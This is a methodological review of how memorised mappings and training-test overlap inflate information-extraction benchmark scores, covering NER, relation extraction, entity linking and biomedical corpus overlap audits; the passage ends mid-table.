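# Lookup tables and memorised mappings in the evaluation of LLM information extraction

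## What an extraction score measures, and how a lookup table can earn it

Information extraction is the automatic conversion of running text into database records. Hospitals use it to turn discharge notes into codes, and drug-safety researchers use it to collect side effects from journal articles. Researchers compare extraction systems on benchmarks, which are sets of documents with the correct answers marked by annotators. A system's score depends on how many of those answers it reproduces. But many of the answers also appear in the material developers used to build the system. A system can return such an answer from storage, whatever the surrounding sentence means, and get the same credit as a system that worked it out from the text.

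### Three tasks on one sentence

Consider the sentence "The patient developed ataxia from phenytoin." Ataxia is a loss of coordination, and phenytoin is a drug for epilepsy.

Named entity recognition (NER) finds the spans of text that name something, called mentions, and gives each a type. For example, it labels "ataxia" as a clinical sign and "phenytoin" as a drug. Relation extraction finds the connections that the text states between mentions and writes them as triples of head, relation and tail, such as (phenytoin, causes, ataxia). Entity linking, which biomedical researchers call concept normalisation, assigns a mention to an entry in a fixed list of concepts. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of some 18,800 signs and abnormalities, ataxia has the identifier HP:0001251.

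In practice the tasks run in sequence, so an early mistake makes the later results wrong too. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) divides the process of turning free text into an identifier into five steps, and points out that a single score for the whole process doesn't show which step failed.

Benchmark builders divide the annotated documents into a training set, which a system may learn from, and a test set, which they reserve for scoring. The usual measures are based on three counts. A true positive (TP) is an output that matches a marked answer, a false positive (FP) is an output that matches none, and a false negative (FN) is a marked answer that the system missed.

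- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of outputs that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of marked answers that the system found.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a text contains two entities, "ataxia" and "phenytoin", and a system marks both but also wrongly marks "patient". Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. Scoring usually requires exact boundaries. Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, describe exact-match F1, pooled over all mentions, as the standard measure for NER, so a system that marks "developed ataxia" instead of "ataxia" gets one false positive and one false negative. When the mentions are already marked and each needs exactly one answer, as in some entity-linking tests, it is enough to report accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items.

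### Lookup tables and where they sit

A lookup table is a fixed list that returns a stored answer for a string and ignores the surrounding text. It might pair "ataxia" with HP:0001251, for example. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) treats such a table as the extreme case of memorising, and generalisation as the ability to handle cases that differ from it.

A lookup table alone can score surprisingly well. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, collected every mention in a benchmark's training set and marked every occurrence of those strings in the test set, taking the longest match when two overlapped. On the disease names in BC5CDR, a set of 1,500 annotated PubMed articles, this list reached an F1 of 67.8, compared with 84.3 for BioBERT, a neural language model trained on biomedical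 text. The list had higher recall than BioBERT on mentions that had occurred in training (96.7% against 93.3%), but its recall on all other mentions was zero.

That list is a training-set dictionary, because its entries come from the benchmark's own labelled examples. A terminology dictionary takes its names and synonyms from an outside source, such as a medical vocabulary. Kim and Kang also combined the two by adding database synonyms to the training mentions, which raised recall on BC5CDR diseases from 61.4% to 67.8%. The whole gain came from new names for diseases that the training set already contained under other names. The larger list did slightly worse on familiar mentions. For example, the databases list "generalized seizures" where the annotators had marked only "seizures".

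Only the training-set dictionary depends on overlap with the benchmark's labels. If the builders re-divide the documents so that no mention string occurs in both the training and test sets, the training-set dictionary finds nothing, while a terminology dictionary is as useful as before, because its entries never came from the training labels. The terminology dictionary instead misses synonyms that its source doesn't list, the problem that *Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Dictionary-based Synonym Generalization* (2023) sets out to solve, and makes errors where the source and the annotators differ on what counts as a name.

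Either kind of dictionary can sit in any of four places.

**An explicit dictionary** is a file. Anyone can open it, count its entries and delete one.

**The prompt** is the text a large language model (LLM) receives along with its task. Developers can add worked examples from the training set to it, or entries retrieved from a terminology. The answers these supply can also be inspected, though the model may still pick the wrong one.

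**Fine-tuned weights** are the numerical parameters of a model after further training on labelled examples. No one can read the entries of a memorised mapping directly from the weights, so researchers infer them from the model's behaviour. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) defines memorisation as the gain in accuracy on the term–identifier pairs used in fine-tuning, and generalisation as the gain on pairs held out of it.

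**Pretrained weights** are a model's parameters after its original training on a very large body of text. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs could give a concept's identifier from its name alone. It used vocabularies whose identifiers don't resemble the names, so a model could hardly give the right code without having stored it in its weights. GPT-4, now several generations old, gave the right code for 37% of the ICD-10 disease categories tested, 13% of Gene Ontology concepts and about 1% of concepts in Uberon, an anatomy vocabulary. Accuracy rose with the number of web pages on which the name and code appear together. For GPT-4 on the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 across 50 groups of concepts sorted by web frequency.

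Bombieri and colleagues found that pretrained weights hold a patchy terminology dictionary, picked up from the web. The weights may also hold the benchmark's own texts or answers, if those were in the pretraining data, which researchers call contamination. The two are hard to tell apart from outside the model, since both produce a correct code without using the sentence.

Where a mapping is stored also affects the kind of error. An explicit dictionary with valid entries never returns a non-existent code, but an LLM producing codes from its weights can. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, to a test set of 68 hospital discharge summaries. When the models had to produce codes from their weights, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes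 they wrote did not exist in the current US release. When the prompt offered five retrieved candidates for each mention, non-existent codes almost disappeared, but the F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 22.6%. The F1 figures need some caution because the researchers work for a company that sells a competing system and used its software to re-annotate the data, a bias they acknowledge. The count of non-existent codes doesn't depend on those annotations.

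### How the share of seen items sets the score

A test mention, concept or relation is seen if it also occurs in the training data, and unseen otherwise. This split gives a simple formula for how much the composition of a test set contributes to a score.

Let a test set have N mentions, of which S are seen and U are unseen. A system gets some number of each right, so

accuracy = (correct seen + correct unseen) / N.

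Multiply and divide the seen part by S, and the unseen part by U:

accuracy = (S/N) × (correct seen / S) + (U/N) × (correct unseen / U).

With s = S/N for the share of seen mentions, this becomes

**overall accuracy = s × accuracy on seen items + (1 − s) × accuracy on unseen items.**

In an invented test of 1,000 mentions, 800 are seen and 200 are unseen. System A relies heavily on stored answers and gets 95% of seen mentions right but only 30% of unseen ones, so it scores 760 + 60 = 820 correct, or 82%. System B makes more use of context and gets 85% of seen mentions and 60% of unseen ones right, but its total is lower, at 680 + 120 = 800 correct, or 80%. A bare lookup table that is right on 95% of seen mentions and gives no answer for the rest scores 76%, only six points below System A.

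Now change s and nothing else.

| Share of seen mentions | System A | System B | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 75% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% |

System A scores higher when s is above 75%, and system B scores higher when it is below. In general, the crossing point is B's lead on unseen items divided by the sum of that lead and A's lead on seen items, which here is 30 / (30 + 10). The systems are the same in every row of the table, yet a leaderboard built on a test set with 80% seen mentions would rank A first, while one with 50% would rank B first by ten points.

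Both shares are realistic. In the English, Spanish and Dutch news benchmarks that Tu and Lignos examined, between 45% and 60% of test mentions were seen, and the share is well above 60% in other benchmarks.

The formula is an identity, so it always holds for the test set at hand. Using it to predict the score on a different test set requires assuming that accuracy within each group stays the same when s changes. This assumption may fail if, for instance, seen mentions in another hospital's notes are more ambiguous than those in the benchmark.

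Recall obeys the same identity, because its denominator is the fixed number of marked answers, and each of those is either seen or unseen. Kim and Kang's figures for NCBI-disease, a set of 793 annotated PubMed articles, allow a check. Their training-set dictionary found 88.8% of seen mentions and no others. With 62.4% of mentions seen, overall recall should be 0.624 × 88.8 = 55.4%, which is exactly the figure they report. (They print that share under "Validation". The share under "Test" doesn't reproduce the recall of any of their models, so the two headings look to be the wrong way round.)

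On the same benchmark, two biomedical language models swap ranks depending on which mentions are counted. BlueBERT has higher overall recall than PubMedBERT (89.5% to 88.9%), but PubMedBERT is ahead on new names for known diseases (81.1% to 80.4%) and on diseases absent from training (77.7% to 76.7%). BlueBERT leads overall because it recalls more of the seen mentions. By the formula, PubMedBERT would overtake it if fewer than about 38% of mentions were seen. These gaps are a point or so and might disappear if the models were retrained, but they show that the order of two good systems can depend on s.

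F1 does not combine across seen and unseen items in this way, because the denominator of precision is the system's own output. A false positive matches no marked answer, so it does not naturally belong to either group. Kim and Kang, and Tu and Lignos, therefore report only recall for their subgroups. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) gives precision and F1 separately for seen and unseen names, which requires some extra rule for sorting the false positives.

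Even with such a rule, F1 over the two groups combined does not weight the seen group by s. F1 equals 2 × TP / (outputs + marked answers), so the seen group's weight is its share of all outputs and marked answers. This weight varies between systems, because a system that outputs more answers for one group gives that group more weight.

A result in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2021) shows the size of the error. Half of the test mentions in CoNLL04, a set of annotated news sentences, are seen. A lookup baseline that gives each seen mention its most frequent training label and leaves the rest unanswered has an F1 of 86.0 on the seen half. Weighting by s would predict an overall F1 of 43.0, but the actual figure is 59.7, which puts the weight on the seen half at 0.69 instead of 0.50. The weight is higher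 because the table outputs nothing for unseen mentions, so they enter the F1 denominator only as missed answers. Recall and accuracy are better measures for computing the contribution of seen items.

### A testable replacement for "understanding"

"Understanding" is too vague to test, though people often infer it from a high extraction score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 78% define the ability they are meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. They recommend a precise operational definition, stated in terms of what a test can observe. Where no agreed definition exists, they suggest at least saying what the ability excludes, such as repeating memorised answers.

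For extraction, two observable conditions can replace "understanding": the system's answer changes when a change in the text alters the correct answer, and its performance holds up on items it has never seen.

The condition on changed text comes from work on contrast sets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts edit test items slightly so that the correct answer changes. The example sentence could become "The patient's ataxia predates phenytoin." Both names are still there, but the text no longer supports the triple (phenytoin, causes, ataxia). A system that still returns the triple has recalled a true fact about phenytoin rather than extracted it from the sentence.

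Ordinary test sets contain a few cases of this sort. In an example from Tu and Lignos, "Newcastle" appears in the training data as a city and in the test data in "the Newcastle star", where it stands for a team. A table built from the training labels will answer "location" every time. Tu and Lignos used a corrected version of an older standard set of English news, in which 85 of the 5,648 test mentions had appeared in training only with a different type. Flair had the best overall recall (93.7%) but found 78.5% of these mentions, while BERT, with 92.4% overall, found 85.3%. Eighty-five mentions are too few to rank the systems firmly, but all five systems tested did worst on this group.

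A system can do well on unseen names without using context, because names have regular forms. Many unseen disease names, for example, end in "disease" or "syndrome". Kim and Kang tested this with "COVID-19", which has an unusual form. BioBERT, trained on NCBI-disease, found 45.7% of the name's occurrences in 5,000 sentences from PubMed abstracts. When they shortened the name to "COVID" and changed nothing else, it found 85.8%. The context supported the answer equally well both times, so the difference came from the name itself.

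In entity linking, storing codes is not a fault, because a system cannot work out a code such as HP:0001251 from the text and has to keep it somewhere. The text can, however, show which concept the writer meant. Born and colleagues give the example of a note stating that a patient was "oriented x1". A dictionary-style match on "oriented" leads to the concept for orientation to person, time and place, but the note records only one of the three. A fair test of linking therefore lets the system consult the terminology and measures whether it chooses the correct entry, including for mentions and concepts that the training labels never covered.

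Both conditions apply to performance on particular items, so a system may well meet them on some items and not on others. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise allows for a single system that combines pockets of memorisation with real understanding.

### When memorising is legitimate

Memorising is a sensible strategy when the deployment data repeat the strings in the training data. A hospital department writes the same few hundred diagnoses and abbreviations year after year, and a dictionary that covers them is cheap, quick and easy to audit. Elangovan and colleagues accept that, with enough varied training data, it may not matter in practice whether a model memorises or generalises. They are concerned about shared benchmarks, where the training set is usually small and its overlap with the test set is a poor guide to the data a user will have.

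The score misleads when someone reads it as a measure of ability on new material. In the invented example, a buyer sees 82% for System A and 80% for System B and chooses A. If only 40% of the mentions in the buyer's own documents occur in the training data, the formula gives 56% for A and 70% for B. The 82% was correct for the test set, where 80% of mentions were seen in training, twice the share in the buyer's documents.

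The remedy is to compare the benchmark's overlap with that of the intended use. Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and advise researchers to pick one whose overlap profile fits the claim they want to make about deployment. A profile has more than one number because test material can repeat the training data's words, mentions and concepts to different degrees.

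The share of seen items in a deployed system's input also changes over time. Kim and Kang note that drug companies replace laboratory names with marketing names, as when CGP-57148B became Gleevec, and that new diseases appear. Each new name lowers s for a system whose training data stay fixed, and the system that relies most on stored answers loses the most. In the invented example, System A's score drops 0.65 points for every percentage point s falls, and System B's drops 0.25. Someone has to keep adding to a dictionary for it to remain the right choice after installation.

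## Relation extraction: repeating triples from the training set

A lookup table for relation extraction stores whole triples. If the training set contains (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln), the table can return that triple for any later sentence that contains both names, even if the sentence doesn't describe a killing. In 2021, Taillé and colleagues measured how much of a benchmark score can come from such repetition. They studied end-to-end extraction, in which a system must find both the mentions in a plain sentence and the relations between them.

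Their models all date from 2020 or 2021 and build on BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters, or on SciBERT, its counterpart for scientific text. The researchers trained each one on the benchmark's labels, so the results are for small fine-tuned models, not prompted LLMs.

### Exact, partial and new matches

Taillé and colleagues compared every relation in the test set with the training set and sorted it into one of three groups.

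- An exact match is a triple that occurs in the training set with the same head, relation and tail.
- A partial match shares its relation and one argument with a training triple, and that argument has the same position (head or tail) in both.
- A new relation is anything else.

Suppose a training set contains only (phenytoin, causes, ataxia) and (lithium, causes, tremor).

| Test triple | Group | Reason |
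|---|---|---|
| (phenytoin, causes, ataxia) | Exact | The whole triple occurs in training |
| (phenytoin, causes, rash) | Partial | Phenytoin is already the head of a "causes" triple |
| (phenytoin, causes, tremor) | Partial | Both arguments occur in these positions, but never together |
| (ataxia, causes, falls) | New | Ataxia occurs only as a tail |
| (phenytoin, treats, epilepsy) | New | Training has no "treats" triple |

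As the last two rows show, a new relation can involve names that occur in the training data.

### The lookup baseline

The lookup baseline, which Taillé and colleagues call the retention heuristic, involves no model at all:

1. For every mention string in the training set, count how often it has each entity type, and store the most frequent one.
2. For every ordered pair of strings that stand in a relation, count the relation types and store the most frequent one.
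3. In each test sentence, output the stored type of every string in the table, and the stored relation of every pair in the table.
4. Output nothing else.

They ran it on the benchmarks CoNLL04, ACE05 (which covers people, places, organisations and vehicles) and SciERC (which covers scientific terms such as methods and tasks).

| | CoNLL04 | ACE05 | SciERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen mentions | 50% | 82% | 23% |
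| Exact-match relations | 23% | 23% | under 1% |
| Label consistency, seen mentions | 98% | 78% | 74% |
| Label consistency, seen relations | 91% | 62% | 74% |
| Baseline F1, entities | 59.7 | 55.1 | 20.1 |
| Baseline precision, relations | 84.1 | 23.6 | 3.5 |
| Baseline recall, relations | 22.5 | 22.3 | 0.4 |
| Baseline F1, relations | 35.5 | 23.0 | 0.7 |

SciERC is the simplest case. Only five of its 974 test relations are exact matches, so the table has almost nothing to repeat.

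CoNLL04 and ACE05 have the same share of exact matches, and the baseline finds nearly all of them in both. But about five in six of its predictions are correct on CoNLL04, compared with fewer than one in four on ACE05. The difference comes from label consistency, which is the share of a string's training occurrences that carry the label it has in the test item. Most mentions in CoNLL04 are proper names, and "President Kennedy" is always labelled as a person. Many mentions in ACE05 are common nouns or pronouns, such as "it", which occurs with every possible entity type and most often with no label. Pairs of such words also appear together in many sentences that state no relation between them, and the baseline wrongly predicts one.

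The lookup baseline does worse on ACE05 than on CoNLL04 for both entities and relations, even though a much larger share of ACE05's test mentions also appear in its training set. So a high share of seen mentions doesn't necessarily make a benchmark easy for a lookup table.

### Trained models on the same split

The researchers then scored three published systems in the same three groups. SpERT finds mentions and relations with one shared BERT and represents a candidate relation by its two arguments and the words between them. Ent-SpERT is a version of SpERT that leaves out the words between the arguments. TABTO fills in a table with a cell for each pair of words. PURE is a pipeline, with one BERT for mentions and another for relations. The scores below are averages of five runs on CoNLL04, and a relation counts as correct if its type and the boundaries of both arguments are right.

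| F1 on CoNLL04 relations | Exact (23%) | Partial (34%) | New (43%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup baseline | 90.9 | – | – | 35.5 |
| Ent-SpERT | 92.3 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 64.8 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| TABTO | 92.6 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| PURE | 90.1 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 68.3 |

On exact matches no trained model beats the lookup table by more than two points, and PURE is slightly behind it. Almost everything the neural networks add on this benchmark comes from the other 77% of relations. Removing the words between the arguments costs SpERT 6.2 points on partial matches and 4.4 on new relations, but nothing on exact matches. (Ent-SpERT still has some access to context, because BERT computes its representation of each name from the whole sentence.)

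A high score on exact matches is not always a sign of retention, though. On ACE05, the lookup table scores 37.9 on them and SpERT scores 84.8. A stored answer for a word like "it" is little use, so SpERT must be using the sentence to some extent. The words between the arguments add nearly eight points on this dataset, even on exact matches.

Some of the gap between exact and new relations comes from missed entity mentions rather than from retention. A relation is correct only if the system finds both mentions, and SpERT's entity F1 on CoNLL04 falls from 95.4 on seen mentions to 81.2 on unseen ones.

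### Benchmarks where nine triples in ten are exact matches

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does it Really Generalize Well on Unseen Data?*, applied the same three-way split to NYT and WebNLG, two larger benchmarks that were standard for triple extraction. Exact matches made up 89.6% of the test triples in NYT and 91.1% in WebNLG, and fewer than 2% were new. CasRel, a BERT-based extractor, scored 90.1 F1 on NYT overall. It scored 93.8 on sentences whose triples were all exact matches and 45.4 on sentences with only new triples.

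They then re-divided the data so that only 14.2% of NYT test triples were exact matches. They picked triples one at a time, rarest first, and moved every sentence containing the chosen triple into the test set, because random re-division never produced a test set with more than about 2% new triples. After retraining, CasRel's overall F1 dropped to 62.9, but its scores within the groups changed much less.

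| CasRel on NYT | Exact | Partial | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 93.8 | 64.6 | 45.4 | 90.1 |
| Rearranged division | 85.8 | 65.0 | 42.3 | 62.9 |

So most of the 27-point drop reflects the new composition of the test set, as expected from the mixture formula. CasRel did about equally well on new triples before and after the rearrangement, but the original test set had too few of them to affect the score.

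Lee and colleagues also replaced the names in some training sentences with random words, which makes it harder to learn a triple by its names. This raised F1 on new triples by 0.4 to 6.4 points in all six combinations of three models and the two rearranged benchmarks. F1 on exact matches fell in three of the six.

The gap persists in more recent work. Luo, Chen and Zhan (2026), in *A Multi-granularity Interaction Network for Relational Triple Extraction*, designed a BERT-based model for triples absent from training. It reaches 89.1 on exact matches in the rearranged NYT and 52.6 on new triples, the best of the models they compared. Among the older systems in their results, OneRel scores higher than TPLinker overall on the rearranged WebNLG (70.9 to 69.1) but lower on new triples (39.2 to 42.9).

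Luo and colleagues use the same definition of an exact match but report lower shares in the original test sets, 77.1% for NYT and 85.2% for WebNLG. They seem to have counted each distinct triple once, since their NYT total is 3,467 triples but their own breakdown shows more than 7,900 in the test sentences. Lee and colleagues' figures are more useful for interpreting F1 scores, because F1 counts a triple each time it occurs.

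### Swapping the head and the tail

These comparisons all use different sentences for repeated and new triples, and the sentences with new triples may simply be harder. Taillé and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they swapped the two names in a sentence and left the other words unchanged. One of their sentences is "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor." Its triple, (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln), is in the training set. After the swap, the sentence is "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth, was an actor", and the correct triple is (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth). A system that still returns the original triple did not get it from the sentence.

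The swap works only for relations that have a direction and join two entities of the same type. The researchers used "Kill" (between people) and "Located in" (between places), and kept only CoNLL04 test sentences with exactly one such relation. This time they also required the right entity types.

| F1 | Original sentence | Swapped: correct triple | Swapped: old triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kill** | | | |
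| Ent-SpERT | 85.1 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| **Located in** | | | |
| Ent-SpERT | 78.3 | 30.3 | 24.8 |
| SpERT | 75.0 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| TABTO | 85.3 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| PURE | 81.2 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

On swapped "Kill" sentences, SpERT returns the original triple more often than the one the sentence now states. Its entity F1 is 91.4 before the swap and 92.6 after, so it still finds the names. TABTO, the best model on the original sentences, is the worst on the swapped ones.

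PURE has the lowest score on the original "Kill" sentences and the highest on the swapped ones, but it still sometimes repeats the original triple. In a sentence about the Warren Commission, the swap has Kennedy firing a rifle at Lee Harvey Oswald's motorcade, and all four models answered that Oswald killed Kennedy. PURE extracted the correct triple from 44.0% of the swapped "Kill" sentences and the original triple from 12.0%, so it gave neither for at least 44%.

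Taillé and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what each relation classifier receives. PURE first finds the mentions and their types, then puts markers around them and classifies the relation from the markers. For Booth and Lincoln, both markers stand for a person, so the markers don't show who killed whom, and the classifier has to get the direction from the sentence. SpERT and TABTO use one representation of each name for both tasks. This representation has to identify the words of the name so that the model can find the mention, and the relation classifier can then learn that this pair of names goes with "Kill" in this order. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. PURE also differs from the others in using a separate BERT for each task, and the names are still in the text it reads.

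Taillé and colleagues call the experiment's small scope an obvious limitation. It covers two relations in one dataset, because only CoNLL04 has the proper names and the close match between relations and entity types that the swap needs. They also note that the model may have learned the old answer from BERT's pretraining instead of the labelled examples. Booth and Lincoln often appear together in ordinary text. The published scores don't separate swapped triples that occurred in training from those that didn't.

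The "Located in" results deserve less weight because the relation's heads are mostly cities and its tails mostly countries, so swapping them can produce nonsense. In one test item, the dateline "MILAN, Italy (AP)" becomes "Italy, MILAN (AP)". The answer scored as correct is then that Italy is located in Milan, but a careful human reader would say the opposite. "Kill" doesn't have this problem, since either person could have killed the other. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) builds a debiased benchmark by replacing names with unfamiliar ones, which also makes a stored triple useless.

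### Entity types and trigger words

A system can also get a new triple right without working out how its two arguments are connected. Two 2020 studies showed this on TACRED, a benchmark of about 106,000 items. Each item marks two entities in a sentence, and the system only has to name the relation between them or say there is none.

Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, describe a shortcut that relies on the types of the two marked entities and a trigger, meaning wording that signals a relation, such as "was born in". If a sentence contains "born" and the marked entities are a person and a date, a model using this shortcut predicts "date of birth". In "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", that prediction is right for Ed and 1561 but wrong for John and 1561. This mistake seldom lowers scores on TACRED, because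 the dataset's annotators labelled only one pair of entities in most sentences, and when a sentence did state a relation, they usually labelled the pair it applied to.

To test for the shortcut, the researchers collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences with several entity pairs of suitable types and labelled 10,844 pairs by hand. A classifier based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, was right on 89.7% of the pairs that had the relation and 42.5% of those that did not. The second figure overstates the general problem because the researchers had used this same classifier to pick out suspicious sentences. Three other models, which were not used to select sentences, scored between 62.9% and 65.3% on the pairs without the relation.

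Retraining the SpanBERT classifier with half of the new examples added to its training data raised its score on unrelated pairs in the other half from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its F1 on TACRED hardly changed, from 70.8 to 71.0, even though the model had largely stopped relying on the shortcut.

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, removed parts of the input and retrained the model each time. These are BERT's F1 scores on TACRED:

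| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 68.3 |
| Sentence with each name replaced by its type | 68.6 |
| Sentence with each name replaced by a neutral marker | 57.0 |
| The two names only | 46.6 |
| The two types only | 27.7 |

BERT gets about two thirds of its full score when given only the two names. The share is higher on Wiki80, a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, where accuracy is 78.1% with names alone and 91.3% with the full sentence. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) also reports cases where models did better with only the names than with the text with the names removed.

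Types alone are much weaker, at 27.7, so they rarely determine the relation. When the sentence is also given, replacing every name with its type does not lower performance. This suggests that a relation classifier on TACRED does not need the names, which fits the idea that type markers help PURE. The names can even cause errors. In the TACRED training data, "Washington" occurs only with the relation for state of residence, and BERT predicted that relation for a sentence saying that a woman was born in Washington state.

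### Evidence on LLMs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have split an LLM's relation-extraction scores by exact, partial and new triples. Luo and colleagues come closest in method, but they tested only BERT-based models. The older benchmarks are still used to evaluate LLMs. *An LLM + ASP Workflow for Joint Entity-Relation Extraction* (2025), for example, reports entity and relation F1 on CoNLL04 and SciERC.

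Such splits do exist for entities. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for names in classical Sanskrit, reports that fine-tuned models, including LLMs, have some of the largest gaps between seen and unseen mentions, while Google's Gemini has a recall of 55.6% to 67.2% on unseen ones. The test set also has 1,227 mentions whose correct type differs from the string's most frequent label. The fine-tuned models gave a wrong label for 27.4% to 32.6% of these, at least as often as they gave the right one. A fine-tuned LLM can still outperform a smaller model on unseen items. In *Auto-Features* (2026), which covers mentions of car features, the LLM's lead over an encoder model grew from 1.6 points on frequent features to 5.5 points on features with no positive training example.

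For relations, the nearest evidence comes from training a model on one benchmark and testing it on another. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open LLM from 2024, on biographical relations in NYT. It scored 0.87 F1 on the NYT test data and 0.45 on a corrected version of TACRED. Without fine-tuning, but with five NYT examples in its prompt, the same model scored 0.52 on TACRED. Differences in annotation may explain part of the drop from NYT to TACRED, and the fine-tuning result comes from a single run.

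NYT also rewards stored facts, and splitting the data differently cannot fix this. Its builders labelled it automatically by matching news sentences with facts in the Freebase database. Arzt and colleagues point out that some labels are therefore not supported by the text, such as a person's nationality in a sentence that never mentions it. On these items, a system gets credit for recalling the fact and loses credit for extracting only what the sentence states.

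Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested direction by reversing the question instead of the sentence. They asked five small open LLMs for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr and then from Niels Bohr to Aage. On one of their two sources, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.7% macro-F1 in one direction and 67.3% in the other. Invented names barely changed either score, so recalled facts about the people can't explain the difference. The wording of the question might explain it, since the expected answer from Aage to Niels is "child", but someone could reasonably read the question as asking what Niels is to Aage and answer "father". Likewise, if an LLM gets the direction wrong after a head-tail swap, researchers would need to test it on the unswapped sentence before attributing the error to memory.

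The three-way split is harder to interpret for a prompted LLM. If the model has never trained on the benchmark's labels, "exact match" means only that the triple occurs in a training set the model may not have seen. If it then scores higher on exact matches than on new triples, the repeated facts may be better known or easier to read, or the benchmark may have been in the pretraining data. For an LLM fine-tuned on the benchmark, the gap before fine-tuning gives a baseline, and any widening afterwards is better evidence that the model retained triples from the labels.

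## Biomedical corpora: measuring how much of the test set repeats the training set

A relation triple recurs only when its two names and the relation between them all recur. Single names recur far more often, and most biomedical benchmarks score names. In May 2026, Leaman and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine measured this repetition in nine benchmarks. Their audit used only the annotated documents and no extraction system, so a benchmark's builders could run it before anyone trains a model on the benchmark.

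### Overlap at four levels

The audit compares the training and test sets at four levels: all the words in the documents, the words inside mentions, whole mention strings, and concept identifiers. At each level, the researchers listed the distinct items on each side and calculated the Jaccard index:

**Jaccard index = items in both lists / items in at least one list.**

If the training list has eight names, the test list has four, and two names are in both, the index is 2 / (8 + 4 − 2) = 20%. These results come from the *Corpus Statistics Dashboard*, which accompanies the paper. Three of the corpora have no concept identifiers.

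| Corpus | Main content | All words | Words in mentions | Mention strings | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Diseases, chemicals | 41.9% | 31.5% | 19.9% | 35.9% |
| CHEMDNER | Chemicals | 38.4% | 26.1% | 15.0% | – |
| AnatEM | Anatomy | 36.0% | 32.5% | 15.2% | – |
| JNLPBA | Proteins, genes, cells | 35.9% | 27.5% | 6.6% | – |
| CRAFT | Many types, full articles | 34.2% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
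| CellLink | Cell types | 33.7% | 27.9% | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| NLM-Chem | Chemicals, full articles | 33.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| NCBI-Disease | Diseases | 28.2% | 21.8% | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| BioID | Many types, figure captions | 25.2% | 19.9% | 13.3% | 14.2% |

In every corpus, whole mentions overlap less than the words inside them, because writers combine familiar words into new names. The size of the drop varies. In JNLPBA, overlap falls from 35.9% for all words to 6.6% for mention strings, and Leaman and colleagues conclude that a system cannot rely much on repeated names in that corpus. They suggest this may partly explain why JNLPBA scores have stayed fairly low.

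In CellLink, only 9.1% of mention strings overlap but 40.6% of identifiers do. Cell biologists build names such as "resting CD4 memory T cells" from a stock of modifiers and cell types, so the same concept comes back under a new name. CellLink has 3.74 distinct names per concept on average, the most of the six corpora with identifiers. It mainly tests whether a system can attach a new name to a concept it already knows. A table of whole strings is of little help with that, but a model that has learned what the parts of the names mean can do well. (The CellLink figures compare the training set with the development set, a second set of annotated documents for tuning systems.)

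Leaman and colleagues describe NCBI-Disease as the opposite case, taking its low identifier overlap (19.6%) to mean that systems must generalise to new concepts. But most of its test mentions refer to concepts in the training set, and the overlap figure is low largely because of how the Jaccard index is calculated.

### Why the index can be low when most mentions are seen

Suppose a training set contains 20 distinct disease names, including "diabetes" and "asthma", and two test sets each contain 20 mentions of the same six names. The test sets differ only in how often each name occurs.

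| | In training? | Mentions in test A | Mentions in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diabetes" | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| "asthma" | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Four other names, together | No | 4 | 18 |
| **Jaccard index** | | 2/24 = 8.3% | 2/24 = 8.3% |
| **Distinct test names seen** | | 2/6 = 33% | 2/6 = 33% |
| **Test mentions seen** | | 16/20 = 80% | 2/20 = 10% |

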